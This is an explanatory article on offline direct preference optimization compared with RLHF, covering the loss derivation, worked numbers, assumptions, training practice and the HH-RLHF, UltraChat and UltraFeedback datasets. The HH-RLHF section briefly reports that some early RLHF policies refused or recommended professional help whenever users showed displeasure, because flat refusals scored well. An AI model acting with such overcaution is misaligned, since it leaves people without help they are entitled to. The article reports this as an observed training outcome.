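# Offline DPO on Fixed Preference Datasets: Stability and Tuning Compared with RLHF

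## What are RLHF and offline DPO, and what is claimed for DPO?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one response as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler route to the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on the subject that many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open when the paper appeared in May 2023. DPO then spread quickly, first to Zephyr-β in October 2023 and later to Llama 3 Instruct and the open Tülu models. Part of its appeal was the claim that it is stable and needs little tuning.

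### Policies and preference pairs

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens, so the model defines a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x. Work on preference training calls the model a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that selects actions. Training shifts probability from bad responses to good ones.

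A model fresh from pretraining on web text tends to continue a prompt instead of answering it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France, which such a model may follow with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training the model to imitate example responses to prompts. Early recipes used about 10,000 examples, and Tülu 3 (2024) used about a million. Both RLHF and DPO normally start from the resulting SFT model.

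Imitation needs somebody to supply a good response, and it carries no information about bad ones. Comparisons are often easier to collect. Suppose the prompt is "My basil is drooping. What should I do?" One response advises feeling the soil, watering if it is dry and waiting if it is soggy. The other remarks that basil is popular in Italian cooking. An annotator picks the first, so it becomes the chosen response and the second becomes the rejected one. The prompt and its two marked responses form a preference pair. The pair records which response the annotator preferred, but not how much better that response is or whether it is good in absolute terms.

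### The Bradley-Terry model and the reward model

To get from such verdicts to a training signal, both methods usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward, and that the scores of two responses fix the probability that a judge prefers one to the other:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

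Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt does not change the probabilities. The model is an approximation, and because it gives each response a single score, it cannot represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). These may well arise when a dataset pools annotators with different tastes.

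A reward model is a neural network that estimates these hidden scores. Developers usually take a language model, often the SFT model, and add a small layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response. They then train it on the preference pairs by minimizing the average of

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen response scores two points higher than the rejected one and rises to 2.13 when it scores two points lower, so pairs the model ranks in the wrong order cause the largest corrections. The trained reward model can score any response, including ones no annotator has seen.

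### The objective that RLHF and DPO share

A policy that simply chased a high reward would soon leave the territory where the reward model is accurate. RLHF therefore adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the SFT model. The objective is to find the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second contains the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's responses. If training has made a response ten times as likely as it was under the reference model, its log ratio is log 10, or about 2.3. With β = 0.1, the penalty for that response is about 0.23 points of reward.

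A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, and a small one lets it move further away to increase reward. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty also preserves variety and keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. β is a hyperparameter, a setting chosen before training, like the learning rate (the size of each update) or the number of epochs (passes through the data).

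### Two uses of the same pairs

RLHF here means training a reward model and then optimizing the policy against it with reinforcement learning, although some writers use the term for the whole field, including DPO. The preference pairs are used only to train the reward model. The policy then generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, classically proximal policy optimization (PPO), updates the policy to increase the score minus the KL penalty. This loop repeats with new responses from the updated policy. The second stage needs prompts but no further human labels. According to Lambert, OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The drawback of RLHF is that it requires training or running several models and generating text inside the training loop.

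Offline DPO trains the policy directly on the pairs. Rafailov and colleagues showed that, under the objective above, the reward can be expressed in terms of the best policy's probabilities, so the policy's own probabilities can take the place of a separate reward model. For each stored pair, training computes how likely both responses are under the policy and the reference model, then reduces a classification loss that falls as the policy shifts probability towards the chosen response relative to the rejected one. This loss uses the same β as the RLHF objective. The policy generates no text during training.

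### Offline, online and on-policy

Training is offline when it uses responses collected beforehand, and online when it samples new ones from the policy as the policy learns. In strict reinforcement learning usage, data are on-policy only if the current policy generated the responses. Lambert points out that work on preference training uses the term more broadly, to include, for example, responses from the SFT model before any preference training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) likewise includes pairs generated by the model in training or by a recent checkpoint (a saved copy of the model).

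Offline data can therefore be on-policy, at least at first. The original DPO procedure samples two responses per prompt from the reference model, has people compare them, and then trains on the stored pairs. Many users download a public dataset instead. Guo, Zhang and colleagues observe in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024) that the responses in such datasets often come from a different model. Even pairs that began as on-policy become increasingly off-policy as training moves the policy away from the model that generated them.

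The DPO loss also works online. In the method of Guo and colleagues, the current policy produces two responses at every training step, a language model picks the better one, and the DPO loss applies to this new pair. The judge must therefore be available throughout training. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often they refreshed the model copy that generates responses. They refreshed it after every update for online training, never for offline training, and every 5, 10 or 100 updates for what they call semi-online training.

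| Method | Responses behind each policy update | Source of the preference signal |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Stored before training | Stored labels |
| Semi-online DPO | From a copy of the policy, refreshed at intervals | A judge or reward model |
| Online DPO | From the current policy | A judge or reward model |
| RLHF with PPO | From the current policy or a very recent copy | A reward model trained on stored pairs |

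Choosing DPO as the loss is thus separate from choosing to train offline, on a fixed dataset, and a weakness of offline DPO may come from either choice. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolated the effect of the data source by training online and offline versions with the same loss and hyperparameters. They used IPO, a close relative of DPO, because PPO needs fresh samples by design and has no obvious offline version.

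### The claim of 2023

The abstract of the DPO paper describes RLHF as "a complex and often unstable procedure". It describes DPO as "stable, performant, and computationally lightweight", with no need for sampling during fine-tuning or for "performing significant hyperparameter tuning". Rafailov and colleagues later write that DPO matched or beat strong baselines with "almost no tuning" ("virtually no tuning" in the discussion). Their models had up to 6 billion parameters.

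The abstract describes a property of the method, while the later passages report what happened when one team tuned it very little. A good result without tuning is some evidence that tuning is unnecessary, but the default settings may just have happened to work well in that case. Distinguishing between these explanations requires changing the settings and measuring how much quality changes.

The paper also uses "stable" loosely. In its theoretical section, it traces instability in PPO-style training to noisy gradients, which is a problem with the optimization. When it later describes DPO's advantage as "fairly stable over the course of training", it is referring to the quality of the responses. Stability can be tested by measuring whether runs collapse, how much results vary between random seeds, and whether quality holds as training continues.

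A collapsed run is usually easy to recognize because the loss diverges or the model's output degenerates. Lambert suggests watching benchmarks whose scores fine-tuning normally barely changes, such as the knowledge test MMLU, where a badly broken setup can lower the score by 10 to 20 points. Studies should report the share of runs that fail.

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed, which fixes chance elements such as the order of the data, produce somewhat different models. But some of the difference in their scores comes from the evaluation itself. When the Olmo 3 team, which develops an open model family, evaluated the same models repeatedly, the standard deviation ranged from 0.16 points on the PopQA benchmark to 1.48 on GPQA. A one-point gap between two seeds on GPQA is therefore weak evidence that the models differ.

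The third measurement compares the best checkpoint of a run with later ones. Tang and colleagues found that quality first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the SFT model, in both online and offline training. This pattern is known as over-optimization. Stability in this sense depends on how soon the decline begins and how steep it is, since a user who stops training too late ends up with a worse model.

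Tuning burden has two parts: how many settings someone must search, and how much quality they lose by keeping the defaults. A method with one sensitive setting needs only a short search, but skipping it loses a lot of quality. Settings that hardly matter add little to the burden, even if there are ten of them. DPO seems to have needed some tuning at first. According to Lambert, it took until about autumn 2023 for people to find data and settings that worked, and the textbook highlights surprisingly low learning rates. Later users could copy those values, so the burden fell mostly on early users.

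Low compute use is another separate advantage, though people can easily mistake it for ease of tuning. Trying six learning rates with each of four values of β takes 24 runs under any method. If each run uses little compute, the search seems easy even when the results depend heavily on the settings chosen.

Final quality, the "performant" in the abstract, is how good the finished model is, as measured by benchmark scores or by how often judges prefer its responses to a rival's. Quality and stability are separate properties, and neither guarantees the other. Lambert describes DPO as simpler and more stable than online reinforcement learning but with a slightly lower ceiling on quality. Lanchantin and colleagues got much better models from online DPO than from offline DPO, but also saw frequent instabilities in DPO training, with learning that suddenly diverged. If a carefully tuned PPO policy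 beats a DPO policy, that result concerns quality and does not test the claim about tuning. If DPO beats PPO at default settings, the result may reflect PPO's need for tuning more than the best model either method can produce.

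## How does DPO train on a fixed set of response pairs?

Rafailov and colleagues derive the DPO loss by solving the RLHF objective for its best policy, rearranging the solution to give the reward, and inserting that reward into the Bradley-Terry model.

### The best policy for a given reward

For a single prompt x, the best policy under the RLHF objective is the one that maximizes the average, over its own responses, of

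r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Dividing by β and reversing the sign turns this into a minimization. Writing r/β as the logarithm of exp(r/β) then gathers everything into one fraction, and the quantity to minimize becomes the average of

log [π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The denominator is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. Summed over all responses, these products do not generally add up to 1, so they do not yet form a probability distribution. Their sum is the partition function:

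Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Dividing each product by Z(x) gives a proper distribution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimize is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The policy does not affect Z(x), so only the KL term needs to be minimized. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π*.

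Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% under the reference model and rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. With β = 0.1, the factors exp(r/β) are 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and the best policy gives the responses probabilities of 18%, 29% and 53%. With β = 1, the factors are nearly equal, so the probabilities (46%, 31% and 23%) stay close to the reference model's.

Nobody can calculate π* this way for a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of exactly 100 tokens. RLHF instead searches for π* with reinforcement learning, while DPO avoids the sum.

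### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) therefore appears in both rewards, and the subtraction removes it:

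P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(β log(π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)))

This expression contains only probabilities that a language model can calculate for a given text, with no reward model or sum over responses.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that dropping Z(x) loses no generality. If two reward functions differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, they predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy. Within each group of such functions, exactly one equals β times the log ratio for some policy, provided that the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. A reward of this form can therefore represent any preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model. Z(x) also cancels for rankings of more than two responses, and the paper's appendix derives a loss for them, although Lambert says that people use this version far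 less.

### The loss, with one pair worked through

The best policy π* is unknown, so DPO puts the policy in training in its place and adjusts it to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The implicit reward of a response is

r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

The margin of a pair is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The DPO loss is the average over the dataset of

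−log σ(r̂(x, chosen) − r̂(x, rejected))

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the implicit reward r̂ in place of the reward network's score. It has no separate KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the reference model builds the KL constraint into the loss implicitly.

Suppose the reference model assigns a log-probability of −50 to the chosen response in a pair and −48 to the rejected one. Such low values are normal because a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The rejected response is therefore e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the chosen one under the reference model. Training starts with a policy identical to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are 0, the margin is 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693.

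Some steps later, the policy gives the chosen response −49 and the rejected one −52. With β = 0.1:

- The implicit reward of the chosen response is 0.1 × (−49 − (−50)) = 0.1.
- The implicit reward of the rejected response is 0.1 × (−52 − (−48)) = −0.4.
- The margin is 0.1 − (−0.4) = 0.5.
- The loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.474.

The policy now assigns the chosen response about 20 times the probability of the rejected one. Most of the margin comes from lowering the rejected response's probability. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used implementation, describes this as typical. Log-probabilities of −51 for the chosen response and −54 for the rejected one would give the same margin and loss, even though the chosen response would be less likely than it was at the start.

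### The gradient and its weight

The gradient of the loss determines how each training step changes the policy. In the main text of their paper, Rafailov and colleagues give it as

−β · E[w · (∇ log π(chosen | x) − ∇ log π(rejected | x))], with w = σ(r̂(x, rejected) − r̂(x, chosen))

Training moves against the gradient, so each pair pushes the log-probability of its chosen response up and that of its rejected response down. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of this push. It is large when the implicit rewards put the pair in the wrong order and small when they already separate the responses in the right order. The table shows the same pair in four possible states of the policy, with β = 0.1.

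| State of the policy | Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved the wrong way | −52 | −47 | −0.3 | 0.854 | 0.574 |
| Start of training | −50 | −48 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| Worked example | −49 | −52 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| Much further on | −45 | −73 | 3.0 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

The derivation in the paper's appendix has the two rewards inside w swapped, which would give the most weight to pairs that are already in the right order. The form in the main text is correct, since the derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to the margin m is −σ(−m). Lambert derives the same sign in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

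The weight DPO gives a pair depends only on the policy's current implicit reward margin between the two responses, so a near tie in quality and an obvious win get the same weight if their margins are equal.

The reference model affects an update only through the weight w, because it is frozen and its log-probabilities drop out of the two gradient terms in brackets. If w were constant, training would keep pushing the log-probabilities of the two responses apart with the same force, however far the policy had already moved.

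Rafailov and colleagues tried this unweighted alternative, unlikelihood training, which maximizes the log-probability of the chosen response and minimizes that of the rejected one, with an optional coefficient to weaken the second part. The resulting model produced nonsense when asked to summarize forum posts, repeating the word "when" dozens of times. The researchers attribute this to the unconstrained minimization. A log-probability has no lower limit, so training can always reduce the unweighted loss by making the rejected response less likely, even if this damages the rest of the model's language. Under DPO, by contrast, a pair whose margin has reached 5 has a weight of only 0.007 and barely affects the policy.

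The paper includes only two of these failed summaries. Its authors used unlikelihood training in their simpler experiment on movie-review sentiment but left it out for summarization and dialogue. The samples show that the unweighted method can badly damage a model, but not how often this happens or whether careful tuning would have prevented it.

### What β does in the loss

The DPO loss calculates rewards by multiplying changes in log-probability from the reference model by β, so a smaller β lets the same preferences move the policy much further. Suppose annotators prefer the chosen response 73% of the time, which means a reward lead of one point under the Bradley-Terry model. To match that rate, the policy must increase the log-probability gap between the two responses by 1/β relative to the reference model. With β = 0.1, the gap must grow by 10, which multiplies the odds of the chosen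 response against the rejected one by about 22,000. With β = 0.5, the gap must grow by 2, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4.

The weight shows the same effect during training. In the worked example, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 without changing the policy raises the margin from 0.5 to 2.5 and cuts the weight from 0.378 to 0.076, so the pair would soon have little influence. With β = 0.01, the margin is 0.05 and the weight is 0.488, almost as high as at the start.

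β also multiplies the whole gradient, which might seem to make it a second learning rate. This matters less than it appears to, because the usual optimizers divide each update by the recent size of the gradients and so largely cancel a constant factor. The β inside the weight has no such compensation.

RLHF applies the KL penalty, weighted by β, to newly generated responses throughout training, and some implementations adjust the penalty during the run to keep the KL divergence near a target. Lambert calls the KL distance in DPO static by comparison, because the dataset and β fix the solution in advance. But β does not set a particular KL divergence, and offline DPO neither tracks the divergence nor limits it directly, because measuring it requires responses from the policy. Lambert considers β easier to tune in DPO than in online reinforcement learning, though its best value still depends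 on the model and the data.

### When DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy

The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF share an optimum under certain conditions, but not that training will reach it or that one method will be less sensitive to its training settings than the other. Claims about stability and tuning therefore need experimental evidence, even if every assumption in the derivation holds.

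DPO's most visible assumption is the Bradley-Terry model. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues point out that RLHF depends on two approximations. The first is that a score for each response can stand in for pairwise preferences, and the second is that a reward model trained on stored responses remains accurate for the new ones the policy generates. DPO avoids the second because it has no separate reward model, but they note that it still relies heavily on the first. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, call the Bradley-Terry assumption unreasonable for labels pooled from many raters, as large datasets require. This objection applies equally to classical RLHF.

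The derivation also assumes enough data to reveal how often people prefer one response to the other. A typical dataset has only one judgment per pair, which, taken literally, implies a preference rate of 100%. The Bradley-Terry model can match that rate only with an infinite reward margin between the two responses. The loss for such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimizes it, whatever the value of β. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports the resulting concern that removing the learned reward model also removes an important source of regularization, so a DPO policy may drift towards always giving the same answer. In practice, training stops long before any margin becomes infinite, and similar pairs with opposite judgments push the margin in opposite directions. Training length therefore partly determines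 how close the policy stays to the reference model, whereas in the derivation only β controls this.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed IPO, a variant of DPO that addresses this problem by giving each pair a finite target. Its loss is the squared difference between 1/(2β) and the growth in the log-probability gap. With β = 0.1, the target is 5, and the loss rises again if the gap grows by more than that.

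The derivation also assumes that the policy is flexible enough to represent π*. It treats the policy as having a separate, freely adjustable probability for every response to every prompt, but a language model calculates these probabilities from shared parameters, so changing one changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example in which this dependence does harm. Three responses, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so all three are equally likely at θ = 0.

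Suppose nearly all the stored pairs compare A with C. Annotators usually prefer A, so DPO raises θ to favor A over C, which also lowers the probability of B, the best response. The finished policy prefers A to B, and its average reward is below that of the reference model. This happens even with unlimited pairs labeled exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower θ and make B more likely, because it trains the policy on the average reward of its responses instead of on how well it reproduces the stored comparisons.

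A model with a single parameter is far more restricted than one with billions, so the example proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show how large it is in practice. It does show that the choice of pairs can change what DPO learns even when every label is right.

Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards, the model can represent the best policy, and both methods optimize exactly. The theorem holds for any number of preference pairs, so a shortage of data does not by itself make the two methods differ in this idealized setting, although it can leave both with a poor estimate of what people want.

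Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods are equivalent only if the best policy favors the chosen response in every pair. This depends partly on the reference model, because the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities under the best policy equals the gap under the reference model plus the difference in reward divided by β. In the worked example, the reference model's gap is −2. If the chosen response's reward is one point higher and β is 1, the best policy's gap is −1, so the rejected response is still 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one.

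That conclusion goes further than the algebra requires. The substitution into the Bradley-Terry model uses the change in each response's probability relative to the reference model, so it remains valid even when the optimal policy still favors the rejected response. RLHF has the same optimum, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Their result is better read as a warning that a poor reference model limits both methods.

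Some researchers argue that DPO can stall before the policy comes to favor the chosen response, because the weight on a pair's gradient shrinks as the policy raises the chosen response's likelihood relative to the rejected one's. The severity depends on the initial gap, which is the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected one's at the start of training. With β = 0.1 and a gap of −2, the weight is still 0.45 when the two responses become equally likely. With a gap of −50, which can arise when the chosen response is much longer than the rejected one, the weight has fallen to 0.007 by that point.

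### A training run from start to finish

A run begins by loading the preference pairs. In Hugging Face's trainer, each record contains a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. In the documentation's example, the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue" and the rejected one is "green". If the records are conversations, the trainer inserts the markers that the model uses to separate turns. The trainer then splits the text of every record into tokens.

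Next, the reference model computes the log-probability of every response. It processes each prompt with a finished response in a single pass, which gives the probability of every response token without generating text. The log-probabilities of the response tokens are then summed, leaving out the prompt tokens. By default, Hugging Face's trainer uses the starting model, as it was before DPO, as the reference model.

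Because the reference model never changes, its log-probabilities only need to be calculated once. Simple implementations keep both models in memory and recalculate these values at every step. Lambert recommends storing them beforehand, which cuts peak memory use by about half. Stored values become invalid if the user updates the reference model during training, and Hugging Face's trainer does not allow the two options together.

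Training then works through the dataset in batches. At each step, the policy calculates log-probabilities for the responses in the batch, the software combines them with the stored values to get the margins and the loss, and the optimizer updates the policy. By default, Rafailov and colleagues used batches of 64 pairs, β = 0.1 and a learning rate that rose gradually to 0.000001 over the first 150 steps. For summarization, they set β to 0.5. With 64 pairs per batch, one pass through 170,000 pairs takes about 2,700 steps.

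To help users follow a run, Hugging Face's trainer logs the average implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, the average margin between them, and the accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. If the policy and the reference model start out identical, the first loss should be 0.693 and the first margin 0. Clearly different values suggest a mistake, such as using log-probabilities from the wrong reference model. Accuracy is uninformative at the first step because all the pairs are tied. After that, the margin and accuracy should rise as the loss falls. Measuring these metrics on held-out pairs helps distinguish generalization from memorization.

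A policy can have high accuracy and still be more likely to write the rejected responses than the chosen ones. Suppose the policy in the worked example gave the chosen response a log-probability of −49.5 and the rejected one −48.5. The pair would count as correct because the chosen response has gained probability and the rejected one has lost it, but the rejected response would still be 2.7 times as likely. These numbers also do not measure the quality of new responses, because the policy does not write any during training. Measuring that requires generating text from saved checkpoints and evaluating it.

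The DPO loss fits in about four lines of code, and a user can start a complete training run with one command. An example from Thinking Machines, an AI company, trains the small model Llama-3.2-1B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.00001. By default, the model named in the command serves as both the starting policy and the reference model. This is convenient, but that model may not be a suitable reference for responses that another model wrote.

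### When the model that wrote the responses is unknown

The natural reference model for DPO is the SFT model that wrote the dataset's responses, but someone who downloads a public dataset may not have that model. Rafailov and colleagues had this problem with Anthropic's dialogue data, whose responses came from a large model they could not identify. No standard SFT model was available for the task either.

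"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" recommends using the original SFT model as the reference model whenever it is available, and otherwise training a substitute to make the chosen responses as likely as possible. In the experiment that lacked an SFT model, the substitute was Pythia-2.8B, a pretrained model, fine-tuned on the chosen responses alone. This fine-tuned model was both the reference model and the starting point for DPO.

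The summarization experiments used a public SFT model for that task without fine-tuning it on the chosen summaries, because the preference pairs came from a different SFT model with similar training.

The DPO loss does not require the responses to come from the reference model. With unlimited pairs covering every possible response, the derivation would work for any reference model that gave each response some probability, but a real dataset covers only a tiny fraction of possible responses. If the reference model would almost never write anything like the stored responses, the pairs compare responses that the policy rarely gives and provide little information about the ones it usually gives. Rafailov and colleagues describe the extra fine-tuning as a way to reduce this mismatch, which they call distribution shift.

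The fine-tuning also tends to make the chosen responses more likely relative to the rejected ones before DPO begins, which helps with the weak starting point that concerns Yang and colleagues. But it cannot recover the unknown model that generated the pairs, because it trains only on the chosen responses and that model wrote the rejected ones too. Both stages also use the same data, so the reference model learns any errors or stylistic habits in the chosen responses, and DPO then measures its changes relative to that model.

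## What is in HH-RLHF, UltraChat and UltraFeedback?

HH-RLHF is the Anthropic dialogue dataset for which Rafailov and colleagues had to train a substitute reference model. Users of offline DPO often take their preference pairs from it or from UltraFeedback. UltraChat is often listed with these two datasets, but it contains ordinary conversations for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and has no preference labels. The best-known recipe, which produced Zephyr, uses UltraChat for SFT and UltraFeedback pairs for DPO.

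Offline DPO collects no new responses, so the whole training run depends on which models the dataset's makers chose to write the responses and which judges they chose to compare them. These choices largely determine how many labels are wrong and how much the responses differ from what the policy would write itself.

### HH-RLHF

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the HH-RLHF data. Crowdworkers, mostly US-based workers on Mechanical Turk, held text conversations with a model. After each message, the worker chose between two responses, and the conversation continued from the chosen one. A conversation typically yielded about four comparisons, so many prompts in the dataset are unfinished dialogues rather than single questions.

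Workers did two tasks. For the helpfulness data, they asked for advice, answers or help with a text and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behavior (red-teaming), for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response. Training therefore has to treat the other response as the preferred one. Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

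Nearly all the responses came from Anthropic's own models with 52 billion parameters, in three batches.

| Models that wrote the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| An early model that behaves much like an untuned one prompted with sample dialogues | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The early model, with a reward model picking the best of several samples (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
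| Models trained with RLHF, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

These add up to about 162,000 comparisons, but the usual figure for the public dataset is about 170,000. Almost all the red-teaming data show the behavior of the earliest model.

Workers could indicate how strong their preference was. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. They chose workers for writing quality rather than label accuracy. When they later compared about 320 labels with the judgments of Anthropic researchers, the workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%. If every comparison had a right answer, and both groups were equally accurate and erred independently, each group would have been right about three-quarters of the time. The sample may have been unusually hard, because the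 reward model was also several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. Bai and colleagues did not expect workers to check facts, and workers often preferred responses with broken web links.

Mislabeled pairs can get a large weight under DPO, because the loss gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks against the label. If the policy has learned a margin of 2 in favor of the truly better response, a correctly labeled pair has a weight of 0.12 and a mislabeled one has a weight of 0.88. If a quarter of the labels in a group of similar pairs are wrong, the opposing gradients balance at a margin of only 1.1, so the noise weakens what the policy learns from the correct labels.

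The helpfulness and harmlessness data in HH-RLHF also conflict. For example, the most helpful response to someone planning a robbery is a detailed plan, but the least harmful is a refusal. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, so they tended to prefer the worse response. Training reward models on both kinds largely solved this problem, especially for larger models.

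The policies were harder to balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, and some early RLHF policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues explain that a flat refusal is easy to learn and scores well on red-teaming prompts, whereas being helpful takes more skill. Their collection method added to the problem. Red-teamers continued each conversation from the more harmful response, so the later turns contain few examples of a good way to handle a dangerous request, such as explaining the problem and trying to change the person's mind.

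Bai and colleagues partly corrected the imbalance by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. They didn't have to change the preference labels, because RLHF needs only prompts at that stage. In offline DPO, the prompts and labels come in the same records, so changing the balance requires removing, adding or reweighting pairs.

*Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an audit of HH-RLHF, found gaps in the range of content, confused concepts of harm and poor-quality items. In its experiments, the safety behavior of models trained on the data also varied with the demographic group involved. Low average harm on the dataset's test prompts is therefore weak evidence of how a model treats any one group.

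### UltraChat

*Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced UltraChat, a dataset of 1,468,352 dialogues between two copies of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), one playing the user and the other the assistant. The dialogues average about 1,470 tokens.

Much of the work on UltraChat went into varying the opening lines. For questions about the world, ChatGPT generated 30 broad topics, 30 to 50 subtopics for each, then ten questions per subtopic and ten more based on each question. Ding and colleagues added questions about the 10,000 people, places and things that occur most often in Wikipedia articles. Other dialogues begin with a request to write something, or to summarize, translate or otherwise rework a passage from the web. The copy of ChatGPT playing the user tended to slip into the assistant's role, so Ding and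 colleagues instructed it to adopt various personalities. They also filtered out excessive thanks.

Each user message in UltraChat has a single response, with no score and no alternative to compare it with. DPO needs a rejected response for every chosen one, so it cannot train on UltraChat as it stands. Ding and colleagues used the dialogues for SFT, training a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model to imitate the assistant's side.

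In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, on all of UltraChat. The resulting model made capitalization errors and opened answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. They corrected the capitalization errors in the dataset, which affected about 5% of the data, and filtered out unhelpful responses, leaving about 200,000 dialogues. This smaller version is now widely available as UltraChat 200k.

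People mistake UltraChat for preference data for several reasons. Researchers at Tsinghua University led both UltraChat and UltraFeedback and gave them similar names. UltraFeedback also takes about 10,000 of its prompts from UltraChat, and anyone who copies the Zephyr recipe downloads both datasets. The mistake also appears in the research literature. *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2024) counts UltraChat among "three preference datasets", but UltraChat has no preference pairs, so the standard DPO baseline in the paper's UltraChat experiments trains on pairs from UltraFeedback.

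Preference pairs can be built from UltraChat. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced SPIN, which treats the stored ChatGPT response as chosen and the model's own response as rejected. Several rounds of SPIN on 50,000 UltraChat dialogues raised a Zephyr SFT model's average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard's standard benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, comparable to models trained on an additional 62,000 preference pairs.

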